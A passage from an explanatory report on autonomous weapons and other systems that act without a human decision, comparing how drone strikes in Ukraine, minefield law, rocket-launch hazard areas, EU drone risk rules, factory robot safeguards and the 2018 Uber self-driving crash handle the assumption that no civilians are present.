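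The mission's strongest claim is that the failure "went beyond mere negligence" because the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The analyst's note cannot support this claim if the planners never saw it. The disregarded warnings about old intelligence could support it, although someone can know that a database contains errors without knowing that a particular building is probably civilian. The Pentagon's report would be the best evidence on this question. The mission also had no access to Iran, and UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) records the mission chair's warning that the findings captured only part of what had happened in the country. The mission's report is not legally binding.

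### Fresh signs and an old record

In Shejaiya, soldiers had correct information that was between one and five days old. It did not help because they explained it away and did not pass it on to those who would meet the hostages. In Minab, the planners received wrong information that was years old. It came as a database entry, which looks much the same whether someone confirmed it last week or ten years ago.

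Minab was also partly a failure to share information, since the analyst's 2019 remarks would probably have been enough to stop the strike. A better connection between the two systems would have helped in that case, but not with a site that no analyst had happened to look at. For such a site, someone would have had to notice how old the record was and order a new check.

The two cases also differed greatly in how much time people had to decide. The soldier in Shejaiya had perhaps a few seconds and thought his life was in danger. He could not have investigated reports from another brigade, so it was safest for him to follow a rule that didn't depend on them, such as not shooting at people with a white flag. The planners of the Minab strike faced no danger from the school, and it was not going to move. They could have postponed the strike on that one target until somebody had looked at a recent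 photograph.

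## Autonomous weapons confined to an area thought free of civilians

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its users can try to protect civilians by sending it only to places where they believe there are none. In June 2026 the magazine New Scientist reported a Ukrainian test that seems to have relied on this approach. In the test, about two years before the report, ten small drones flew to a set area near the ruined city of Bakhmut and attacked what they found there while nobody watched.

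### The test near Bakhmut

The account comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the drones were quadcopters that flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an onboard AI model searched for targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy said there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed".

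The Ukrainians sent piloted drones to look at the area afterwards and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". They could infer from the bodies who had died, but not what the soldiers were doing when the attacking drones found them. It is also unclear what most of the ten attacking drones hit. Several may have attacked the same truck, crashed, or strayed to a place where nobody looked.

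Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he had a reason to advertise what they can do. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. dev.ua describes the prohibition as covering only attacks on enemy personnel, which would allow the Ukrainian drones that reportedly found and attacked vehicles by themselves in 2023. Kokhanovskyy said the restrictions had kept his project from going further, but officials at the same event indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies how to loosen them.

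### What the launch decision assumed

Whoever launched the drones had to decide in advance that everything the drones might attack was a lawful target. If Kokhanovskyy's description is right, the software did not try to distinguish soldiers from anyone else, so only the choice of area protected civilians. As in Vietnam's free-fire zones, people were treated as targets because of where they were.

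The belief that the area was empty had some basis. Fighting had destroyed much of Bakhmut and the neighbouring town of Chasiv Yar, and most of the inhabitants had left. But Ukrainian officials estimated in April 2024 that about 700 people still lived in Chasiv Yar, down from about 12,000 before the war. It is not known whether any of them lived within reach of the drones.

The unit may have searched the area with piloted drones before the launch, but its information would still have been at least ten minutes old when the attack began. Someone walking at five kilometres an hour covers about 800 metres in that time, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres. A family fetching water or an aid worker driving to a cellar could have been well outside the area at launch and inside it when the drones arrived.

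The ten drones had no radio link, so nobody could stop or redirect them after launch, even if a soldier spotted a civilian through another drone's camera. Gunners cannot recall a shell either, but it usually lands within a minute or so. The longer a weapon flies and searches by itself, the longer its users have to rely on what they knew before launch. They also cannot carry out their legal duty to call off an attack when civilians appear.

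Small Wars Journal points out that such weapons may leave no video or operator logs, which makes unlawful attacks harder to verify and easier to deny. The lack of records also makes honest mistakes harder to learn from. An army could use these drones for a year and still have little evidence about whether the areas where it used them were free of civilians.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a large city in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that no pilot had guided the drone. According to Ukrainian experts and officers, its operators had programmed it to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close,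 its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. The drones carried cameras and a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, but had no antenna through which a pilot could have steered them. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

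These findings show that the drones flew without a pilot, but not that they chose targets. A drone can also fly to a fixed point by comparing the ground below with stored images, and the investigators found terrain images on the unencrypted computer. The code is more important evidence, because the investigators said it showed which types of target the software could recognise and attack.

Reporters photographed the computers inside two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Readers have to trust Ukrainian officials about that drone, and those officials have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considered the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting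 with autonomous AI. She said these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone of this kind.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths were reported. The tests are compatible with the narrower version of Ukraine's prohibition if the drones attack only equipment.

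Near Bakhmut, the drones could attack anything, but only in an area that their users thought was free of civilians. In Zaporizhzhia, the software searched for a particular kind of object in the middle of a city. Local air defence officials said that Russia had aimed its test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. No one could have believed that a working petrol station would be empty. A petrol station that serves the public is normally a civilian object, so the attack would probably have been unlawful even with a pilot. But a pilot watching the video could have seen people running and turned the drone away, though he might not have.

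### The fenced minefield

A landmine also attacks without a human decision at the moment it explodes, and the law on mines is older and stricter about the area around them. In 1996, states adopted Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The United States, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol.

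Article 5 of the protocol covers anti-personnel mines, but not anti-vehicle mines or mines that an army scatters from a distance by artillery or aircraft. An army may lay the mines it covers outside a fenced area only if they reliably destroy or deactivate themselves. No more than one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

Mines that do not meet this standard must lie in an area with a marked perimeter. Military personnel must monitor the area, and fencing or other protection must "ensure the effective exclusion of civilians". The markings must be durable and visible to a person who is about to enter. Before abandoning the area, the army must clear the mines or hand the area over to another state's forces that accept the same duties. If enemy action drives the army out, the protocol suspends these duties until the army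 regains control.

There is a limited exception for mines that spray fragments in one direction. Troops may use them without a fence for up to 72 hours if they stay close by and watch the area to keep civilians out.

Article 5 requires the army to keep civilians out of the area, not just to believe they are absent. If the boundary of a drone's search area exists only in its software, it doesn't keep civilians out, because nobody on the ground can see it and there may be no soldier there to turn people back.

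The minefield rule can fail because fences decay, people take the wire, and armies leave in a hurry. It did not satisfy most governments for long, and in 1997 they agreed a separate treaty, the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether for the states that join it. The United States and Russia have not joined, so Article 5 still matters for them.

### Red Cross proposals and the draft of December 2025

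In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use. It also proposed limiting the situations in which armies use them, for example to those where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Humans would have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene.

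The Red Cross uses the absence of civilians as an additional safeguard for weapons that attack objects. Under its proposals, nobody could send drones to hunt people even in an area without civilians, so the Bakhmut test would have been unlawful however carefully someone had checked the area.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives because of how an army uses them or where they are, and they can become civilian again before the weapon arrives. In the paper's example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. A decision to attack the bus is much more likely to become wrong over time than a decision to attack a warship.

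The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) included several of these ideas in its draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of attacks that a system can carry out by itself. To make harm to civilians less likely, they should also keep these weapons inside a "defined perimeter" and use them only against military objects.

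| Rule or proposal | Boundary | Civilians in the area | Control once the weapon is in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II, Article 5, for mines without reliable self-destruction | Marked perimeter | Fencing or other means must keep them out | Military personnel monitor the area |
| Red Cross position of 2021, for weapons that attack objects | Limited area | Use could be restricted to places where none are present | Humans supervise and can intervene |
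| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | "Defined perimeter" | States should reduce the likelihood of harm to them | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both |

The December draft therefore called for a perimeter, as around a minefield, but not for a fence or guards. It contained no specific duty to keep civilians out or to watch the area during an attack, although it restated the general duty to take precautions. A drone with no radio link could meet the draft's condition on deactivation by carrying a timer. The measures were recommendations, since the draft set out what states "should" do, and the group had agreed that no part of the text was final until all of it was.

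### Whether an empty front line makes these weapons safer

Drones have made the land on both sides of the front in Ukraine so dangerous that few civilians remain in much of it. A weapon that attacks only there will mostly encounter soldiers. Kramer reports that some experts even want to require AI in future weapons, because a drone that can check its target before it strikes is safer than a bomb or shell that can't.

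This is a good argument for software that checks for reasons not to attack. A drone that attacks only tanks, and turns away when it detects people on foot nearby, could spare civilians whom a barrage would kill. But by its maker's account, the Bakhmut drone searched for anything it could attack, which can be more dangerous than artillery for a civilian in the area.

Take one civilian somewhere in a square kilometre, and a shell that lands there at random and kills anyone within 30 metres. The chance that it kills the civilian is

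π × 30² / 1,000,000 ≈ 1/350

If a searching drone finds and attacks half of the people in the same area, the civilian's chance of dying is one in two. An army would have to fire about 240 shells at random to create the same danger. The drone is therefore less dangerous to the civilian than a long bombardment, which was common around Bakhmut, but more dangerous than a few shells. In either case, being right about who is in the area matters more when the weapon is good at finding people.

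The proportion of victims who are civilians also depends on how many soldiers are in the area. If it holds 200 soldiers and ten civilians, and the drones find all of them equally easily, about one victim in 21 will be a civilian. If 190 of the soldiers withdraw overnight, the proportion rises to one in two, even though the drones and the boundary have not changed. A low proportion of civilian deaths on one day is therefore weak evidence that the weapon can tell soldiers from civilians.

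Front lines move, and the civilians who stay behind are often old or ill. The attacker's own troops may advance into an area programmed into the weapon the day before. Both sides in Ukraine jam satellite navigation, and a drone that miscalculates its position can cross its boundary without detecting the error.

Even in an area with no civilians, the law of war protects some people. It forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and on medics doing their work. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of violating these protections.

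A video link lets a drone's pilot see when a soldier is trying to surrender. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to the camera of a Ukrainian drone, and its pilot spared him and guided him to Ukrainian lines. Nobody would have seen those gestures if he had made them to one of the ten drones a year later.

The law protects anyone whom an attacker should, in the circumstances, recognise as being out of the fight. Artillery is lawful even though it cannot accept a surrender either, and a gunner several kilometres away often has no chance to recognise such a person. But a drone carries a camera up to one particular person, so an army that chooses not to look at the picture has a weaker excuse for failing to notice a surrender. Software might learn to recognise a surrender, but it would also have to cope with soldiers who are hidden by smoke, unable to raise their arms or pretending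 to give up.

### What the United States and Russia want

The United States argues that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it listed ways autonomy could reduce civilian casualties, including munitions that deactivate themselves and more accurate weapons. Its policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Since 2023 the directive has also required a system to complete its attacks within the time and area its users intended, or else stop or request further instructions.

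The directive does not require a person to approve every target. This flexibility can make practical sense for a ship under missile attack, whose crew may have only seconds to respond and can often see that no civilians are nearby. It is harder to defend for drones searching for people on land. Small Wars Journal urges the US government to clarify when commanders may take humans out of the decision, and to support international standards for testing and accountability instead of a ban that adversaries might ignore.

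Russia also considers existing law sufficient. It accepts that humans must remain responsible, but wants each state to decide how to exercise control. It has argued that autonomous weapons may make fewer mistakes than human operators. The Red Cross agrees that existing law applies, but considers it too general for these weapons and wants a treaty with specific prohibitions and limits.

### What survived in September and November 2026

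By July 2026 the expert group's draft no longer contained the restriction on targets, which had been in the same clause as the "defined perimeter". In August the Red Cross asked states to restore the target restriction, but did not ask for the perimeter. It still considered the draft a strong basis for treaty talks, because the draft continued to prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited. The draft also contained detailed measures on human judgement and control, and required the functions that identify and attack targets to be predictable and reliable.

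On 5 September, 128 countries agreed on a final report, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) says that US and Russian diplomats spent the last 15 hours of the talks revising the text and removed the requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that they forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Both accounts rely on the same Washington Post report, which cited anonymous sources.

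Losing the predictability requirement matters especially for weapons confined to an area, because a commander who has checked the area for civilians can rely on that check only if the weapon will predictably stay there and attack what he expects.

The report did keep a reference to human control, though delegates changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". They also kept a broad working definition of an autonomous weapon. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers weapons that pick their own targets within a category, which would include the Bakhmut drones and the one in Zaporizhzhia as their makers and investigators describe them.

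States can dispute how much the reference to control requires. Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A state with a similar reading could argue that an officer who chooses the area before launch has exercised enough control. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

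The CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva in November, was to decide on negotiations. Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how supporters of a treaty weakened their proposal through the night to try to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still included an offer to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

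The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue one elsewhere. Russia and the United States could not veto strict limits in such a treaty, but would be bound by them only if they joined.

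## Rocket ranges, drones and factory robots, where absence is measured

A company that launches a rocket from the United States has to calculate how many people the flight might hurt, then check on launch day that people are where the calculation assumed. European drone operators make a similar calculation before riskier flights, and factories surround robots with gates and sensors that stop the machines when someone comes close. Designers of these checks expect some staff and members of the public to ignore or miss warnings.

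### How much risk a rocket launch may pose

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches. Its rules limit the expected number of casualties, meaning people killed or seriously injured. For each place where debris might land, an analyst multiplies three figures:

expected casualties = chance that debris lands there × area it endangers × people per unit of area

The analyst then adds up the results for every place and every type of failure. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), gives the limits for each launch.

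| Who is at risk | Limit per launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole, except people in aircraft | 1 expected casualty in 10,000 launches |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1 million chance of becoming a casualty |
| Staff of neighbouring operations as a whole | 2 expected casualties in 10,000 launches |
| Any one of those staff | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Aircraft | 1 in 1 million chance of being hit by dangerous debris |

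Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 100 chance of dropping debris on a stretch of coast where 20 people live per square kilometre, and the debris would endanger a total of 1,000 square metres, or 0.001 square kilometres. The expected number of casualties is

1/100 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.0002

or 2 in 10,000, twice the limit for the public. If the stretch covers ten square kilometres, it has 200 inhabitants, and each of them faces a risk of 1 in 1 million, which is just acceptable. The launch is too dangerous only because there are so many of them, so the company could meet both limits by getting 100 people to leave for the afternoon. FAA's *Control of Hazard Areas* (2022), a guidance document, accepts partial evacuations of this kind.

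The company therefore has to know roughly how many people are on the coast, but it doesn't have to assume that the coast is empty. The rules require population data that is "reliable, accurate, and timely" and shows where people are at different times and what kinds of buildings and vehicles they are in.

The limits apply to each launch separately. A site with 100 launches a year, all at the limit, would cause one casualty a century on average. Someone who was at the most dangerous permitted spot for every launch would face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000.

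### Hazard areas and the search for boats

Launch companies have to look for boats because no census covers them. Before a launch, the company works out hazard areas, the regions of land, sea or air that it must publicise, survey, control or evacuate. The area for ships must contain, with 97 per cent probability, all the dangerous debris from a normal flight, such as used rocket stages. It must also include any water where dangerous debris would have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing on or near a vessel.

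Sailors learn of these areas from official notices, radio broadcasts and signs in harbours. The company must watch the areas closely enough to confirm or correct the assumptions in its analysis, and it may not launch until the presence of people there meets its safety criteria. According to the eCFR, its procedures must establish who can order a hold and give that person direct access to real-time safety information.

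FAA guidance also covers how often a search may miss someone. In its example, a person at a certain spot would face a risk of 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the individual limit. The chance of a missed detection there should therefore be below 1 in 100:

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

The guidance rates a dense network of ordinary and infrared cameras, monitored by both software and people, as extremely effective. It gives a much lower rating to radio requests for boats to report their positions. Monitoring ships' tracking signals misses the many small boats that don't transmit them. Where nobody has measured how often a method misses people, the company may justify an estimate with a qualitative argument, so the 1 in 100 may be partly guesswork.

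Search results also go out of date. A boat travelling at 20 knots covers five nautical miles in 15 minutes, so a company that stops looking 15 minutes before lift-off should have searched at least five nautical miles beyond the edge of the hazard area, and further if the danger lasts for several minutes.

### Two launches stopped by boats

On 27 October 2014, a sailboat about 26 feet long stopped the launch of an Antares rocket from Wallops Island in Virginia. The rocket, built by Orbital Sciences, was to carry supplies to the International Space Station. NASA, which runs the range, had to keep a hazard area of about 1,400 square miles clear. Its staff began radioing boats nine hours before a launch. Seven or eight patrol boats joined the effort four hours before, and a radar aircraft, a spotter plane and a helicopter joined three hours before.

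The radar aircraft's crew found the sailboat early in the countdown and called it several times without an answer. The spotter plane then made low passes and dipped its wings, a standard signal when radio fails, but the sailor did not respond. The launch team held the countdown 12 minutes before lift-off. According to Spaceflight Now's *Errant boat scrubs Antares launch from Virginia*, the team briefly resumed the countdown in the hope of launching ten minutes late, then gave up for the day. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the launch window was ten minutes long. At its speed of about four knots, the boat could have covered two-thirds of a nautical mile in that time.

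The sailor had entered a published danger zone, where the authorities could fine or arrest boaters. The launch team still treated whoever was on board as someone to protect. In Vietnam's free-fire zones, by contrast, ignoring a warning could count as proof of hostility.

The Antares lifted off the next evening and exploded within seconds. Nobody was hurt. The wreckage fell close to the pad, so a boat far out at sea would have been safe from that failure. But a rocket that fails a minute or two into flight can drop debris much farther out.

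Holding a launch can be expensive. On 25 March 2026, a vessel entered the danger zone off Andøya, in northern Norway, shortly before the German company Isar Aerospace was due to launch its Spectrum rocket. The broadcaster NRK, cited in Militarnyi's *Norway Postpones Rocket Launch Due to a Boat in the Space* (2026), reported that it was a fishing boat with tangled gear. The crew may have known where the zone was but been unable to leave it.

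Isar Aerospace first blamed the boat and a countdown reset that overran the launch window (*Mission ‘Onward and Upward’ scrubbed*, 2026). A day later, it added that the engine fuel had warmed up during the 15-minute hold and that the shortened countdown left no time to deal with it (*Statement on Qualification Flight Scrub*, 2026). The company at first postponed the launch by only two days, so the boat explains little of the delay that followed. The mission reached orbit on 5 September (CAA Norway, *Successful Rocket Launch from Andøya Spaceport*, 2026).

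A rocket can't be called back after lift-off, but many carry a flight safety system that ends the flight if they stray too far, for example by cutting the engines. AVweb's *FAA Warns of Growing Space Launch Risks to Aircraft* reports that if a launch fails, air traffic controllers can also activate a "debris response area" and send aircraft around it.

### The people under a drone

In the European Union, many drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules are assessed using the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). The current version is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), published by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

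The operator first looks up a ground risk class in a table. The column depends on the drone's size and top speed, and the row depends on the highest population density in the area where the drone could come down.

| People per square kilometre | Drone up to 1 m | Drone up to 3 m | Drone up to 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
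| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| More than 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

A larger drone sweeps a larger area when it crashes. SORA assumes an impact area of 6.5 square metres for a one-metre drone, 65 for a three-metre drone and 650 for an eight-metre one. Each step to the right or down in the table therefore usually means about ten times as many people struck per crash, and adds one class. A flight with a final class above 7 falls outside SORA, and the operator has to change the plan or consider certifying the drone much like a crewed aircraft.

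Take a drone with an impact area of 200 square metres, or 0.0002 square kilometres, over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre. The average number of people struck per crash is

50 × 0.0002 = 0.01

Then a music festival opens in one of the fields, with 5,000 people per square kilometre:

5,000 × 0.0002 = 1

If everyone struck dies, the drone can meet SORA's target over the farmland with one crash per 10,000 flight hours, but over the festival it could crash only once per million hours. A drone just reliable enough for the farmland would therefore crash 100 times too often over the festival. The number of people hit also varies widely around the average, since a crash at the edge of the field might hit nobody and one in front of the stage might hit ten people.

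The impact area is also an estimate. EASA explains in separate guidance that the model assumes a crashing fixed-wing aircraft, because this produces a larger impact area than other kinds of crash. This estimate may be too cautious for a drone that drops almost straight down.

### Claiming that the ground is controlled

An operator who keeps uninvolved people out of the area can use the table's top row. Under SORA, a controlled ground area contains only people involved in the operation, who should have been told about the risk and explicitly agreed to take part. The area includes a buffer around the flight zone, where the drone might fall if it goes out of control. Under a common rule of thumb, the buffer is as wide as the drone's height above the ground. For a flight at 100 metres over a site 200 metres square, the operator would have to control an area 400 metres square, four times the area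 of the site.

For a three-metre drone over a suburb, the claim lowers the ground risk from class 6 to class 1. If there is also very little risk of hitting another aircraft, the required level of assurance falls from V to I on a six-level scale. The national authority may then accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the requirements, whereas at level V the design needs a certificate from EASA.

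For a controlled ground area, EASA makes the operator fully responsible for ensuring that nobody else is present, and specifies only that the authority "may request evidence" of how. An operator might fence the site or post a marshal on every path. An operator who instead claims to have cut the number of people at risk by 99 per cent, for instance by flying only at certain times, has the flight's risk class lowered by two, and the authority or a body it designates must validate the claim. The controlled ground area brings a much larger reduction in this example, but the operator's evidence is less certain to be checked.

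Operators can also gain one class by watching the ground during the flight and steering away from people. The crew has to see the "vast majority" of the area it flies over. This helps while the drone is under control, but after an engine failure the crew may see a family below and have no way to avoid them.

### What roofs change, and what the census misses

Sheltering lowers the number of people a crash can reach. If nine in ten people in a town of 5,000 per square kilometre are inside buildings that the drone cannot break through, only 500 per square kilometre are exposed. The drone in the example would then strike 0.1 people per crash instead of one. SORA lowers the risk class by one or two for sheltering, depending on the strength of the evidence. Sheltering does not help at the festival, where everyone is outdoors, or against a drone heavy enough to break through a roof.

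The population figures come mostly from maps. EASA's *Guidelines on static population density data* (2025) recommends an EU-wide map based on the 2021 census, which governments plan to repeat every ten years. The map divides Europe into squares of 100 by 100 metres and assumes that everyone is at their official home. It is fairly accurate for a residential street at three in the morning, but it may show a park or beach as almost empty when it is crowded at noon in July.

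The errors in the map and the benefit of sheltering are linked, because people at home are both on the map and under a roof, while people who have gone to the park are missing from the map for that square and have no roof. An operator who relies on both the map and sheltering for a daytime flight may therefore undercount the people in the park and overestimate their protection.

EASA tries to correct for this with a second map, which shows how people use the land. It marks places where the census figure is probably too low, including railway stations, industrial sites, parks and sports grounds. It does not mark ordinary arable land, which covers 21 per cent of the land surface, so neither map would show a festival in a ploughed field. However, SORA requires operators to have procedures for finding out whether an outdoor crowd may gather within one kilometre of the flight zone, and phoning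 the local council would probably be a better way to find out than checking a newer census.

### How people came to be inside robot fences

Most large factory robots work in a cell, an area enclosed by a fence. The gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Closing the gate should not restart the robot. Someone has to restart it deliberately from outside, after checking that the cell is empty.

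The switch detects only whether the gate is open, so if a worker walks in and a colleague closes the gate behind him, it sends the same signal as it would for an empty cell. Workers can also climb the fence, squeeze through a gap left for a conveyor belt, or tape a spare key into the switch so that the robot keeps running with the gate open. In a 2006 survey by Germany's accident insurers, respondents estimated that workers bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time. The survey was not specific to robots, but the motive is much the same, because stopping production for every small task slows the job.

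In July 1984 a 34-year-old die-casting worker in Michigan got past the safety rail around a working robot, apparently to clear away scrap metal. The robot pinned him against a steel pole, and he died five days later. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated and found that he had finished a week's training in robotics only three weeks earlier.

The best US figures come from Larry Layne of NIOSH, in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). Layne searched the written descriptions of deaths in a national census of fatal work injuries for words related to robots, and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Fixed robots were involved in 83 per cent of them. In 78 per cent, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these deaths happened during maintenance.

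The study probably missed some deaths because whoever described them did not mention a robot. It also cannot show how dangerous robots are per hour of work, because nobody recorded how long people spent near them. But the deaths during maintenance show that a fence designed to keep production workers out gives little protection to people whose job takes them inside.

In 2016, a robot killed Regina Elsea, aged 20, at a car parts factory in Alabama. The line had stopped, and she and three colleagues had gone into the robot's station to clear a sensor fault when it restarted and crushed her. The standard precaution is lockout, in which each person cuts the power and secures the switch with a personal padlock before entering. Nobody can restart the machine until everyone has come out and removed their locks.

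### How far away a robot has to stop

A cell can also do without a fence if sensors track people and the robot stops before anyone reaches it. Engineers call the necessary gap the protective separation distance. It is the sum of six terms:

- the distance the person can walk while the system reacts and the robot stops
- the distance the robot travels before it begins to brake
- the distance it travels while braking
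- the distance an arm or hand can reach past the edge of the sensor's field before detection
- the possible error in the person's measured position
- the possible error in the robot's position

Suppose that the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot, moving towards the person at one metre per second, takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. Designers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot moves 0.10 metres before braking and, if it slows evenly, 0.15 metres while braking. With 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm, 0.10 for sensor error and 0.05 for robot error, the distance is

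0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.85 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.89 metres

A heavier robot that moves at two metres per second and needs a full second to stop would require 3.96 metres, more than many factories can spare. The system can shorten that distance by slowing the robot as someone approaches.

The walking speed is also an assumption about who is present. In the first example, a person running at three metres per second would cover 1.20 metres instead of 0.64, so the gap would be more than half a metre too short. A wet floor has a similar effect if the person slips forward.

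The current edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was published in 2025 and includes rules on separation distance that had been in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including fences and sensors. Whoever builds the installation has to assess the risks of cleaning, repair and fault-finding as well as normal production. For work inside the fence with the power on, the standard provides a manual mode that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. In this mode, the robot moves only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position, and it stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard in panic.

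### When the check fails or the answer is unclear

| Practice | If the check finds someone | If the check is uncertain or breaks down | Where it remains weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launch | Hold until the risk is within the limits | Hold if the criteria are not met | Small boats that nobody detects |
| Drone flight under SORA | Crew steers away, if it is watching the ground | Operator may fall back on broad density categories | Old census data, crowds outdoors |
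| Robot fence | Opening the gate stops the robot | A well-designed interlock stops the robot if a wire breaks | Bypassed switches, people already inside |
| Separation sensors | Robot slows or stops | A detected sensor fault stops the robot | Running people, blind spots |

Stopping is the safe choice for a rocket on the pad and usually for a robot, so designers can treat doubt as a reason to stop. A robot that has already trapped someone is an exception, because rescuers may need to move it. A drone in the air, however, has to come down somewhere. If its operator learns mid-flight that the map was wrong, landing at once may be more dangerous than flying on to an empty field, so most of the SORA assessment has to happen before take-off.

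None of these rules helps when the check misses someone. A launch team that misses a boat believes the water is clear, and a taped-down gate switch sends the robot's controller the same signal as a closed gate. Launch companies have to compare their assumptions with the data after each flight and resolve any differences before the next one, but a boat that nobody saw may not show up in the data unless debris hits it. A factory can find a bypassed switch more easily by opening every gate once a week and checking that the robot stops.

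## Self-driving cars and pedestrians the design did not expect

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But she was not at a crosswalk, and Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere other than at crosswalks.

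Nobody can fence off a city street, so a self-driving car has to recognise people and predict where they will go. Its designers may fail to plan for some people, as Uber's did, or the car may fail to recognise someone they did plan for. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost track of a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. More recently, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children.

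### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo XC90 and put a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

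| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took the woman for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
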